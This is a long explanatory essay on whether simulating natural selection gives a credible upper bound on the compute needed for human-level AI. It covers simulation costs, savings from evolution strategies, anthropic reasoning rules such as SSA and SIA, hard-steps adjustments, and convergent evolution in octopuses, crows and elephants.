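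Cotra expected brains to take more computation to simulate than their environments. She observed that programs that play video games take roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and thought the programs had more room to grow. This is reasonable for large brains, since a human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s uses 2,000 times as much computation as a Minecraft world. But the same world doesn't need less computation when the animal in it has a smaller brain, and for a worm at 10^4 FLOP/s it uses 50 million times as much as the brain. So the environment's share of the computation probably matters most in the early stages of a simulation, when the animals have tiny nervous systems, unless the early worlds are very crude.

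The computers also have to keep the boundaries between plots consistent, because things move from one plot to the next, as Sempere pointed out in response to the budget. This limits the speed of the run. To get through 600 million years of evolution in one year, the computers would have to simulate each second in less than two nanoseconds, and light travels only about half a meter in that time. Every plot would need some 600 million graphics cards to keep up, and signals could not cross such a machine fast enough for an animal at one end of the plot to react to an animal at the other. Somebody who could afford all the FLOP would still have to wait much longer than a year, which is a problem for the dated claim even if the budget is right.

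### Simulating atoms

A blogger writing as Meandering Moose reached a far larger figure in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. When a person learns, brain activity changes the brain, so it makes sense to measure learning by neural computation. But natural selection acts through survival and reproduction, which depend on the heart, the gut and the weather as well as on neurons. Meandering Moose concluded that an upper bound on evolution's computation has to include all of these, and proposed starting at the level of molecules.

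The estimate assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, and one FLOP per atom per second:

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 atoms × 1 FLOP/s per atom × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP.

The post gives the total as 10^70, but its inputs multiply to 10^60, and Ahuja and Schmidt treat the larger number as a typo. 10^60 FLOP is still 10^19 times the anchor, so the correction makes no practical difference.

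The inputs are very rough. Meandering Moose did not derive the factor of a million, and conceded that one FLOP per atom per second was probably much too low, because each atom's behavior depends on the atoms around it. Programs that simulate molecules typically advance in steps of about a femtosecond, so each atom needs around 10^15 updates per simulated second. That alone would raise the total to at least 10^75.

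Meandering Moose is right that neurons have no special status in natural selection, but that does not mean a simulation has to reproduce the atoms. A heart matters to selection because it keeps the animal alive, and a few lines of code can make a simulated animal's survival depend on its circulation without modeling blood cells. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between what evolution took and what people would need to produce intelligence by a similar process. The atomic figure concerns what evolution took, and would constrain people only if they insisted on copying nature in full.

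Shulman and Bostrom considered that possibility and thought such extreme pessimism was probably not well founded. They also considered evolving robots in the real world, which would remove the need to simulate physics. But the robots would have to live and reproduce in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

| Simulated world | Total FLOP | Compared with the evolution anchor |
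|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^-14 |
| One simulated atmosphere, at Ahuja and Schmidt's figure | 4 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^-12 |
| About one graphics card per 100 square meters of the Earth | 4 × 10^40 | 0.4 |
| A graphics card of 10^11 FLOP/s for every worm | 10^48 | 10^7 |
| Every atom at 1 FLOP/s | 10^60 | 10^19 |

### The coarsest world that would be enough

The table covers more than thirty orders of magnitude because nobody knows how much detail a world needs. Sempere suggested first identifying the least detailed world in which natural selection could be expected to produce intelligent life, and then working out how much computation it would take to simulate that world.

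Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much compute a simulated world would need, but gave up. They spent about five hours trying to extrapolate from existing simulations, but could not tell how the compute would grow in a world with many more interacting parts. They spent about another fifteen hours trying to work out how little detail the world could have. One idea was to simulate only what humans, or our sharpest-sensed ancestor, could perceive. That would leave out things such as microbes, which no ancestor could perceive but which had a large influence on human evolution.

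They stopped mainly because the answer would no longer be an anchor. Cotra's figure is somewhat credible because it is based on a process that did produce human intelligence. A smaller world with fewer animals might be enough, but any estimate of the computation it would need would depend on speculation about what evolution could have done without.

This is a problem for the evolutionary argument in general, not only Cotra's version of it. The main evidence that natural selection can produce human-level intelligence comes from one very rich world. Each simplification reduces the computation a simulation needs, but also makes it less like the case that we know worked. Life on Earth therefore doesn't prove that the computation planned for a Minecraft world would be enough, and the worlds that researchers have built so far are far from settling whether it would be.

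Shulman and Bostrom thought a world unlike nature might even be better. A designer could reward abstract reasoning and general problem solving directly, whereas natural selection often favored fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They noted that AI programs already worked in very abstract environments, such as simple games and theorem-proving systems. This is plausible, but it makes the designer's job harder, because replacing nature with a set of tests requires deciding what counts as intelligence. If specialized tricks can pass a test, selection will favor those tricks.

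### Waste that a designer could avoid

Shulman and Bostrom also gave reasons to think a designer could need far less selection than nature used. Most natural selection had little to do with intelligence. A large part of it may have gone into the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, which a computer doesn't need because it runs on electricity. Selection also went into arms races between parasites and immune systems, in which each side has to keep evolving to avoid falling behind.

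Even where intelligence was useful, selection for it was often weak. Better brains can use more energy and take longer to mature, which may cancel the benefit. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to use what it learns. Improvements that bring only a small advantage spread slowly, which delays later improvements that build on them.

Natural selection also searches inefficiently. It can get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse, even when a better design exists further away. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it makes no use of the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. A programmer could exclude the lethal mutations and set gradually harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom thought it plausible that a computer could measure an animal's competence with short tests, using far fewer operations than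 the animal's brain performs in a lifetime.

They thought these improvements could plausibly save many orders of magnitude, but found no basis for saying whether that meant 5, 10 or 25. The table applies each figure to the evolution anchor and to the top of their own range, which assumes very detailed models of neurons.

| Saving, in orders of magnitude | Left of 10^41 FLOP | Left of 3 × 10^51 FLOP |
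|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^36 | 3 × 10^46 |
| 10 | 10^31 | 3 × 10^41 |
| 25 | 10^16 | 3 × 10^26 |

In the table's lowest case, human-level intelligence takes 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about ten seconds. People have run evolutionary programs for far longer without producing human-level intelligence, so if Cotra's figure is about right, no method yet tried saves anywhere near 25 orders of magnitude. In the highest case, it takes 3 × 10^46 FLOP and the project is hopeless. The largest known training runs, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, would be enough in only two of the six cases.

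The savings may also overlap. A test that directly rewards intelligence both removes the parasites and strengthens the selection, so we cannot estimate a separate factor for each and multiply them. And some of the waste may have been useful. Predators shorten lives, which makes learning less valuable, but animals use their brains partly to avoid predators.

### A guess from 2014

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contains a version of the same estimate. In autumn 2014, a member of an online group reading the book tried to itemize the savings in the comments on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*.

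The commenter took the cost of rerunning evolution to be between 10^30 and 10^40 FLOP/s for a year. A successful project might be worth $500 billion, which would pay for about 10,000 very large supercomputers, or 10^20 FLOP/s. That left a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude. The commenter then suggested three ways to close it:

| Change | How it would help | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing work between similar organisms | Evaluating many variants together, as gradient methods in effect do | 10 orders of magnitude |
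| Faster tests | An hour in a carefully designed environment replaces a human life | 5 orders of magnitude |
| Better variation | Better mutation rates, and fitness estimates that use past performance | A few orders of magnitude |

Together these would total about 18 orders of magnitude, nearly all of the larger gap. The commenter saw a more than 1% chance that, given enough motivation, a clean theoretical understanding of evolution would have made the project tractable at the time. This is almost a complete budgeted claim, but the probability depends on a theory that nobody had.

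Another participant replied that the estimate covered only the neurons and omitted the fitness function. Sempere made much the same point years later. The participant called the neurons the easiest part of the problem and asked what series of tasks would allow a general intelligence to beat specialized algorithms. The savings listed in the comment do not help answer that question.

The two largest savings are also much smaller for worms. An hour is about a two-hundred-thousandth of a human generation, hence the five orders of magnitude. For a nematode that lives for ten days, the saving would be a factor of only 240. Worms account for nearly all of Cotra's total, so most of the computation would shrink by little more than two orders of magnitude.

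The saving of ten orders of magnitude comes from comparing backpropagation, the procedure that gradient descent uses to calculate its adjustments, with testing a network's connections one at a time. Backpropagation takes about twice as much computation as running the network once, while testing takes at least one run per connection. The advantage therefore grows with the size of the network. It could reach a factor of 10^10 for a network with tens of billions of connections, but cannot be more than a few thousand for a worm with 7,500 synapses.

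Backpropagation also needs a score that changes smoothly when a connection changes, and whether an animal gets eaten usually does not change that way. A program that follows calculated gradients is no longer an evolutionary simulation, because it does not copy variants and let the better ones multiply. The largest reduction in computation on the 2014 list therefore comes mostly from giving up evolution. It makes AI look more feasible but does not reduce the computation that an evolutionary simulation would need.

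### Measured comparisons with gradient training

We can partly check these guesses against recent work on large neural networks. Evolution strategies are methods that start with one network, make many copies with small random changes, and score each copy. They then shift the original toward the changes that scored well, and repeat. This is simpler than natural selection, because all the copies have the same parent and the programmer supplies the score. But it uses only scores, so comparing it with gradient descent gives some idea of how much less efficient a search is without gradients.

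Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, derived how accurately such a method can estimate the gradient. For a table of m × n weights (the numerical strengths of a network's connections), and changes small enough that the score responds in a straight line, the average squared error relative to the squared size of the gradient is

[mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r] / N.

N is the number of random changes tried, and r is their rank, a measure of how complicated each change is. The term mn, the number of weights, is by far the largest. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 17 million weights, so it takes about 17 million random changes to reduce the error to the size of the gradient. The 2014 comment was therefore right that the advantage of gradients can grow in proportion to the number of weights, at least for someone who needs an accurate gradient.

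Trying millions of changes is hard on ordinary hardware because the computer has to move a full set of random numbers through memory for every copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called EGGROLL, which builds each change by multiplying two thin tables of random numbers. In the simplest case, 8,192 random numbers replace 17 million, and by Kaya and Hashemi's formula, this increases the squared error by less than 0.1%. EGGROLL made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster at large population sizes.

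Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch using evolutionary populations of up to 1,048,576, compared with at most 1,440 in a well-known earlier study. Their model reached 3.40 bits per byte on text it had not seen. This measures how poorly a model predicts each next character on average, so lower is better. A model of a different design, trained with backpropagation, reached 3.58. The result shows that an evolutionary method can train a language model from random weights, but neither model was good, as strong language models get below one bit per byte.

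The result does not show that evolution needs as little compute as gradient descent. At the largest population, each evolutionary update needs at least 1,048,576 evaluations of a sequence of text. A gradient update on a batch of 16 sequences, the size used in the experiment, takes about as much compute as 48 evaluations. By that count, one evolutionary update takes more than 20,000 times as much compute as one gradient update, although EGGROLL's model used less demanding integer arithmetic and the two methods may need different numbers of updates.

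Comparisons like this depend on how one counts computation. *EvE* (2026), which presents an alternative to a standard gradient-based optimizer, notes that researchers in evolutionary computation usually count evaluations, which leaves out the computation used by gradient steps. Its experiments measure the computation each gradient step takes on the same hardware and problem, and count it toward the same budget. A fair test of the savings would need to do the same for runs that start from scratch.

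Evolution strategies do much better when the network has already been trained. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the method beat GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on the number puzzle countdown, with only about a hundred random changes per update. Kaya and Hashemi's formula implies that for a billion weights, the squared error of such an update would be about ten million times the squared size of the gradient.

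A likely explanation is that most of this error changes the weights in ways that barely affect the score. A trained model probably has many slightly different versions that are all competent, and some happen to be better at the puzzle. The errors may still harm the model's other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticized Qiu and colleagues for relying largely on one dataset and not thoroughly examining how continued training degrades the model. It extended the comparison to more datasets and reported that models trained this way lose abilities they had before.

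Sarkar and colleagues found that training a language model from random weights required large populations, whereas fine-tuning worked with small ones. Gradient descent had already done the difficult part of training the fine-tuned models, so the runs from random weights are the relevant ones for an evolutionary simulation. A simulation would start with even less, because Sarkar and colleagues designed the network themselves and trained it on text that people had written.

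Kaya and Hashemi made evolutionary methods more efficient by using one evaluation per random change where EGGROLL uses two. Their method halved the squared error for the same amount of evaluation in the parts of a language model they measured, and it gave statistically significant improvements in eleven of fourteen fine-tuning experiments at equal running time. A model with 8 billion parameters gained 14 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. These advances are useful, but a factor of two in evaluations and a factor of a hundred in hardware speed are far from five orders of magnitude, let alone 25. The larger savings on Shulman and Bostrom's list may exist, but these experiments did not achieve them.

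### When a language model proposes the changes

The most impressive recent results from evolutionary search come from a different kind of system, in which a language model writes the new candidates. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs and scores each one automatically. It prompts a language model with some of the better programs to write an improved version, then tests the result and adds it to the collection if it is good enough. Later systems work in much the same way.

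AlphaEvolve counts as an evolutionary simulation, but it uses a language model to propose changes instead of making them at random. A random change to one digit of 111011 has a one-in-six chance of producing six ones, whereas a language model that understands the task will change the right digit the first time. Nearly all random edits to a real program do nothing useful or break something, so an informed guess has a much greater advantage there. Turing hoped an experimenter would have this advantage over natural selection.

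However, the informed guesses come from a system that learned from human writing and so already has much of the ability the simulation is meant to produce. Including that training in the compute budget would not solve this problem, because a simulation that starts from simple creatures has no human writing to learn from.

AlphaEvolve's success is therefore good evidence for the argument from problem difficulty, which allows engineers to use any method that works, but very weak evidence for the argument from evolutionary algorithms. A more informative experiment would keep AlphaEvolve's tests and its rule for choosing parents, replace the language model with random edits, and measure how many more trials the search then needs.

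## Whether one success on Earth shows that success was likely

The estimates so far assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough to produce human-level intelligence. It was enough on Earth, but any species that asks how hard its own evolution was will find that evolution succeeded, whether such species appear on one living planet in 10 or one in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

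Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compared intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it is easier than that. Intelligence doesn't give us the same evidence, because nobody can expect to live on a planet where it never evolved. This reasoning also applies to lucky events that came before intelligence. *Observer selection effects* lists a stabilizing moon, a giant planet that deflects comets and the chemical coincidence that produced cells, and points out that every intelligent species would have such coincidences in its past.

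Shulman and Bostrom call the two extremes Non-hard Intelligence, under which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and Hard Intelligence, under which it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Both evolutionary arguments work only if something close to Non-hard Intelligence is true.

The selection effect can hide only so much difficulty. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) put the number of stars in the observable universe at about 10^22. If every star had a living planet and nothing existed further out, Hard Intelligence would leave a chance of only 1 in 10^978 that anyone existed at all, so our existence would be overwhelming evidence against it. Its odds of one in 10^1000 are therefore plausible only if the universe is enormously larger than the part we can see, as some cosmological theories imply. Odds of one in a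 million don't require a larger universe, since 10^22 living planets would include about 10^16 successes.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what a person may infer from existing. Shulman and Bostrom worked with the two leading rules:

- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. The reference class is some group you belong to, such as humans or intelligent beings.
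- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) tells you to favor hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do, other things being equal.

Shulman and Bostrom use "SIA" for the two rules combined. To apply it, you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it predicts whose situation is indistinguishable from yours, then rescale so the probabilities add up to one.

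They illustrated the difference with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into the other rooms. You know all this, and then you learn that your room is one of the first ten.

Under SSA, you start with even odds, because everyone in the reference class is in your situation whether the coin lands heads or tails. Then you learn your room number, which is one of the first ten. Everyone is in those rooms after heads, but only 1% of people (10 in 1,000) are after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.

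Under SIA, you weight each outcome by the number of people who would be in your situation. Before you know your room, that number is ten after heads and a thousand after tails, so tails is 100 times as likely. After you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the number is ten either way, so the odds become even.

| | Probability of heads under SSA | Probability of heads under SIA |
|---|---|---|
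| Before you know your room | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After you find it is one of the first ten | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Each rule makes us 99% confident at one stage and leaves us undecided at the other, so we can't decide which rule is right just by objecting to extreme confidence.

Shulman's slides make SIA more intuitive with a comparison. A radio station flips a coin and calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. SIA treats existing as something like getting the call. The comparison works only if you could have failed to exist in the same way that your phone could have failed to ring. People who reject SIA tend to deny this.

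### One planet in ten or one in a million

A simplified example shows what the rules imply about evolution. Suppose that, before taking your own existence into account, you think it equally likely that human-level intelligence evolves on 1 in 10 planets with life or on 1 in a million. Suppose also that a trillion planets have life, and that every intelligent species has the same number of members, all with evidence like ours.

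The easier hypothesis then gives 10^11 intelligent species and the harder one 10^6. Under SSA, with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, you ask what share of them would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet. The answer is 100% on both hypotheses, so our existence doesn't favor either one and the odds remain even.

Under SIA, you compare how many observers would be in your situation on each hypothesis. There are 10^11 / 10^6 = 100,000 times as many on the easier hypothesis, so the odds become 100,000 to 1 in its favor. Your confidence in it would rise from 50% to 99.999% without any evidence from fossils or neurons.

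SSA still allows learning from evolutionary history. If 1% of planets with civilizations have sonar under one theory and 90% under another, finding sonar on Earth favors the second theory by 90 to 1. Shulman noted that under SSA, the evidence from evolution does not produce extreme ratios, so the answer depends on how likely a person already thought it was that intelligence evolves easily. They have to look at abilities that evolved more than once, such as those of crows and octopuses, and at how late in Earth's history we appeared.

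### The reference class

SSA gave even odds because the reference class contained only evolved intelligent beings. Neal derived the general rule. Let D be the number of observers who have exactly your evidence and C the number in the reference class, with subscripts for the hypotheses A and B. If A and B start out equally likely, the odds of A against B are

(D_A / C_A) / (D_B / C_B) under SSA, and D_A / D_B under SSA combined with SIA.

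In the combined rule, SIA multiplies each side by its C, which cancels the C that SSA divides by. The choice of reference class therefore doesn't affect the result, as long as the class includes everyone who could have your evidence.

Under SSA alone, the choice of reference class can matter a great deal. Suppose we widen the class to all animals with brains, and every living planet has about the same number of them, far more than there are people. C is now almost the same on both hypotheses, while D is 100,000 times larger on the easier one. The odds become 100,000 to 1, exactly as under SIA. Anyone using SSA therefore has to decide whether a mouse counts as an observer, which no fact about evolution will settle, before drawing any conclusion about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

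Neal found this unreasonable, because the choice of a reference class doesn't reflect any belief about the world. In another of Neal's examples, there will be 10^12 humans in all, and Jupiter has either no intelligent beings or 10^16 of them. Under SSA, if the reference class includes all intelligent beings, being human lowers the odds that Jupiter is inhabited by a factor of 10,000. If Jupiter beings are slightly too unintelligent to belong to the class, being human doesn't change the odds.

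SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end soon. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* describes a version in which you are roughly the sixty-billionth human. Under one hypothesis, 100 billion humans will ever live, and under another, 10^18 will. A random human is ten million times more likely to have your birth rank if the smaller total is correct, so SSA shifts the odds toward early extinction by that factor. Many people take this as a sign that SSA is flawed, although some philosophers accept the conclusion.

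### Conclusions that barely depend on evidence

SIA cancels the Doomsday Argument exactly, but it also has troubling consequences. If Hard and Non-hard Intelligence are equally likely at first, SIA makes Non-hard Intelligence about 10^1000 times more likely than Hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all other evidence favored Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a person who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. Biologists could not realistically find enough evidence to change that person's mind.

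The problem is worse if there could be infinitely many observers like us. Under SIA, anyone who gives that possibility any nonzero probability must become certain that it is true. Ćirković considered SIA an ad hoc way to escape the Doomsday Argument. It is reasonable to prefer a theory because it is simple, even if it also implies many observers, but he saw no good reason to prefer a theory just because it implies more of them.

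SIA is also less favorable to easy evolution than the simple calculation suggests, because it counts only observers who see what we see, and we see no sign of other civilizations. If intelligence evolved on one living planet in ten, another civilization might have colonized the Earth before humans appeared, leaving nobody here to see an empty sky. Shulman and Bostrom answer that SIA still favors easy evolution if there is even a small chance that the sky looks empty for some other reason, such as interstellar travel being impossible. Suppose this chance is only 0.1%, and in all other cases the easier hypothesis leaves no observers like us. The odds then fall by a factor of 1,000, from 100,000:1 to 100:1, which is still a large update.

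Simulated people could reduce it much further. Bostrom's simulation argument is that if computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilizations might run so many that simulated people with our experiences vastly outnumber people outside simulations. Under SIA, even a small initial probability that we are simulated becomes near certainty, because that hypothesis implies so many observers. The number of observers like us would then depend mainly on how much of the universe's computing material civilizations claim. According to Shulman and Bostrom, intelligence has to evolve often enough for civilizations to claim a large share, but evolving more often than that adds few observers.

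This nearly removes the update in the smaller case. Neal estimates that a typical galaxy has about 10^11 stars, so success on one planet in a million could still produce up to 100,000 civilizations per galaxy, which could probably claim most of the available resources. SIA would then barely favor one in ten over one in a million, although it would still rule out one in 10^1000. The figure of 100,000 to 1 therefore holds only if we accept SIA and ignore simulated observers.

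### Conditioning on all the evidence

Neal thought both rules unnecessary. He proposed updating in the ordinary way on everything you know, including all your memories. The evidence is then that someone with exactly those memories exists, and you compare how probable each hypothesis makes that evidence, without using a reference class.

In the smaller case, let ε be the tiny probability that an intelligent species produces somebody with your exact memories. The probability that such a person exists is about 10^11 × ε on the easier hypothesis and 10^6 × ε on the harder one, which is again a ratio of 100,000 to 1. Neal's method usually gives the same answers as SIA, but he considered it better justified because people reason the same way about any other evidence.

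The calculation works only if the probability that somebody has your exact memories is far below one under both hypotheses. Neal estimated that even if each of a brain's 10^11 neurons stored only one bit, there would be about 10^(30 billion) possible sets of memories, so we shouldn't expect a universe of ordinary size to contain a duplicate of you. In an infinite universe, however, somebody with your memories almost certainly exists under either hypothesis, so the ratio of the two probabilities falls to one and the method gives no reason to prefer easy evolution. The method also fails for ordinary science in such a universe, because somebody somewhere will have made every possible observation. Neal mostly set infinite universes aside for this reason.

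He tested the rules by imagining other observers. Suppose that a few intelligent beings made of plasma live in every star, whatever happens on its planets. Those in the Sun begin with even odds between the two hypotheses. Then they look at the Earth and find people. The chance of finding them was 1 in 10 on one hypothesis and 1 in a million on the other, so their odds become 100,000 to 1 in favor of the first. If they and we tell each other everything we know, we have the same evidence, and it would be strange for us to stay at even odds.

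A defender of SSA can avoid the disagreement by putting star-beings and people in one reference class. The star-beings would then at first favor the harder hypothesis by 100,000 to 1, because a random observer is more likely to be a star-being if there are fewer planetary species. Finding people on Earth would bring them back to even odds, the same odds we give. This is consistent, but it requires the star-beings to draw a firm conclusion about life on planets merely from not living on one. Neal admitted that his example does not strictly refute SSA.

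Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, made a related argument about catastrophes. Several researchers had claimed that we can learn little about extinction risk from Earth's past, because no one could observe a past in which life had ended. Thomas replied that we should base our beliefs on the evidence we have, and that whether we could have observed different evidence does not matter by itself.

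One of his examples is a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Normally she can learn nothing about small fish from this catch, because the net could not have caught them. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small ones. What she can infer from the catch therefore depends on how likely she was to have such a net if the pond contained small fish.

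For evolution, we need to ask how likely we were to exist if intelligence is hard to evolve, and the answer depends on how we describe the evidence. Intelligence was 100,000 times more likely to evolve on this particular planet under the easier hypothesis, but it was almost certain to evolve somewhere under both. Neal's companions have a natural reason to use the first description because they would have been watching the Earth anyway, whereas we pay attention to the Earth only because we evolved here. Neal's example gives us good reason to treat our existence as evidence for the easier hypothesis, but the infinite case shows that the strength of this evidence depends on cosmology as well as logic.

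The best-known objection to SIA imagines a philosopher who is certain, without doing any astronomy, that the universe contains ten trillion intelligent species rather than ten. Neal thought the force of SIA depends on why two theories predict different numbers of observers. He thought no clear conclusion follows if they disagree about the size of the universe, but that SIA gives the right answer if they agree about its size and disagree about how densely observers are spread through it, as in the question about evolution.

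### Luck as a multiple of the budget

If few planets evolve human-level intelligence, a simulation of one planet will usually fail. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, the forum post containing Erdil's energy estimate, was mainly about this problem. Erdil proposed dividing the computation by the probability that it is enough. A success rate of 1 in 10 would raise the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^42 FLOP, and 1 in a million would raise it to 10^47. Under Hard Intelligence, the anchor would be 10^1041 FLOP, which no engineering could make feasible.

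Even these budgets would not guarantee success. If evolution succeeds on one planet in a million, a million independent runs have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and reaching a 95% chance takes about three million runs.

The choice between SSA and SIA also changes the probability that a single run of 10^41 FLOP would succeed, much more for people who doubted that intelligence was easy to evolve than for those who thought it might well be. For someone who starts with even odds on the two hypotheses, SSA gives about 5%, the average of 1 in 10 and 1 in a million, and SIA gives about 10%. For someone who starts by giving the easier hypothesis only 1 chance in 1,000, SSA gives about 1 in 10,000 and SIA gives 9.9%.

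### Erdil's adjustment

A reply to Erdil's post argued that, to overcome bad luck, running one simulation N times as long is much more useful than running N simulations and keeping the best, so the budget should grow by much less than a factor of N. Ahuja and Schmidt attribute this point to John Schulman (not the Carl Shulman who wrote with Bostrom). Erdil agreed, but noted that N could be arbitrarily large in an infinite universe. Even a budget that grew extremely slowly with N would then have no upper limit.

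To limit N, he used the economist Robin Hanson's model of "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly and visibly change the space they control. In Hanson's median scenario, as Ahuja and Schmidt report it, one such civilization arises for every 10^20 planets. In the model, evolution has to pass several hard steps, each expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson estimated that there are about six such steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.

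If success requires n hard steps, doubling the time available multiplies the small chance of success by 2^n, so with one step the chance doubles. Raising a chance of 10^-20 to near even odds would therefore require running the simulation about 10^(20/n) times as long. A real planet would not stay habitable for that long, but a simulated one could because its sun need not burn out.

| Hard steps | How many times longer the run must be | Evolution anchor after the adjustment |
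|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 FLOP |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^47 FLOP |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 FLOP |
| 12 | 50 | 5 × 10^42 FLOP |

Erdil concluded that the adjustment was probably within six orders of magnitude, so Ahuja and Schmidt give a range of 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. The table shows that this range is about right for three or more steps, but not for one or two. With 10^20 separate runs, the total would be 10^61 FLOP regardless of the number of steps.

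The saving depends on a simulation being able to recover after it goes wrong. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which the first nervous systems to appear might never be able to develop into human-level intelligence, and the animals that have them might fill every niche where a better kind could have started. Running that simulation a thousand times longer would not produce human-level intelligence, so the designers would have to start again.

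Hanson's figure of one civilization per 10^20 planets is also uncertain, as Ahuja and Schmidt stress. It counts only civilizations that expand, so intelligence itself could be much more common. The figure also depends on which of the disputed rules for reasoning about observers we use. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* notes that Hanson and his coauthors implicitly used SSA, while other researchers have applied SIA to similar models. We therefore still have to choose between the rules if we use Erdil's limit.

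Another participant asked whether evolution on Earth could just as easily have been unlucky as lucky, in which case luck would widen the range by about an order of magnitude each way without shifting its center. Erdil replied that the apparent absence of aliens makes bad luck hard to believe. If intelligence usually evolved more easily than it did here, we would expect to see other civilizations.

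Erdil also gave an argument for making no adjustment. Most of the luck may have come early, for example in the origin of life, which programmers do not have to repeat. In Hanson's model, the hard steps tend to be spread evenly through a planet's history, hundreds of millions of years apart. The change from apes to humans took only a few million years, which Erdil considered too short for a hard step. If everything that matters for general intelligence arose in that period, the evolution anchor can stay at 10^41 FLOP. He said he was unsure about this.

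His doubt was reasonable, because the recent change could still include one very lucky event. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a brain with two parts, an easy one that ordinary selection can improve and a hard one that contains most of the complexity. For a long time, a crude substitute does the hard part's job in a few narrow situations. Then, somewhere between chimpanzees and humans, the hard part appears by sheer luck and takes over the substitute's connections. This would look like a rapid improvement in an existing brain.

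Shulman and Bostrom used the same kind of model as Erdil but drew a weaker conclusion, that there was probably at most one hard step since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. With a single hard step, the chance of success grows only in proportion to time, so running one world for longer would have no advantage over running more worlds side by side. If that step had a one-in-a-million chance of happening on Earth, the anchor would rise to about 10^47 FLOP either way.

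## What convergent evolution and the timing of life's history show

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages. We would not be here if our ancestors had not evolved everything that human-level intelligence depends on, but our existence did not require distantly related animals to evolve any of it. If one of them did evolve one of these abilities, that is evidence that the ability is fairly easy to evolve, as with sonar, even for someone who follows SSA.

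### Clever animals outside the human line

Shulman and Bostrom pointed to three groups of animals whose last common ancestors with humans lived at very different times:

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Some of their abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, passing on ways of using them, deceiving rivals to protect stored food |
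| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, empathy, recognizing themselves in a mirror |

Humans, octopuses, earthworms and nematodes share an ancestor, a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

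More recent comparisons have had similar results. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) notes that animals other than primates can solve puzzle boxes, and that wolves and dogs follow another animal's gaze. It quotes a 2019 review by Roth and Dicke, who found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other species.

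Elephants, crows and octopuses provide evidence about different parts of the route from worm to human. Elephants are the most like us, but their lineage split from ours after the mammalian brain had evolved. Crows also started from a vertebrate brain. Of the three, only octopuses evolved a large brain separately from almost nothing, so they are the main evidence for the earliest part of the route. They are also the hardest to compare with us, since about two thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms.

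Even so, these cases are strong evidence that minds like a crow's can evolve from simple nervous systems without extraordinary luck. If a simulation starts with the right kind of simple nervous system, its designers probably don't need to run millions of worlds to get a mind like that.

### Luck that all these animals share

In its summary of the argument, the 2026 survey *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants as unbiased evidence. It is unbiased only about what happened after their lineages split from ours, because they share with us any luck that came before.

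Some of this luck, such as a favorable solar system or a quiet geological history, would matter little in a simulated world. Neurons are more of a concern because, according to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so observation selection could hide any amount of difficulty in evolving them. Computer models predict the behavior of single neurons well, but may still be missing something important.

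The common ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes evolved many times with very different designs, but they all use proteins called opsins, which animals inherited from a common ancestor along with regulatory genes such as PAX6. An obscure feature of early nervous systems could likewise have made intelligence possible in several lineages, and that feature could have been extremely unlikely to arise.

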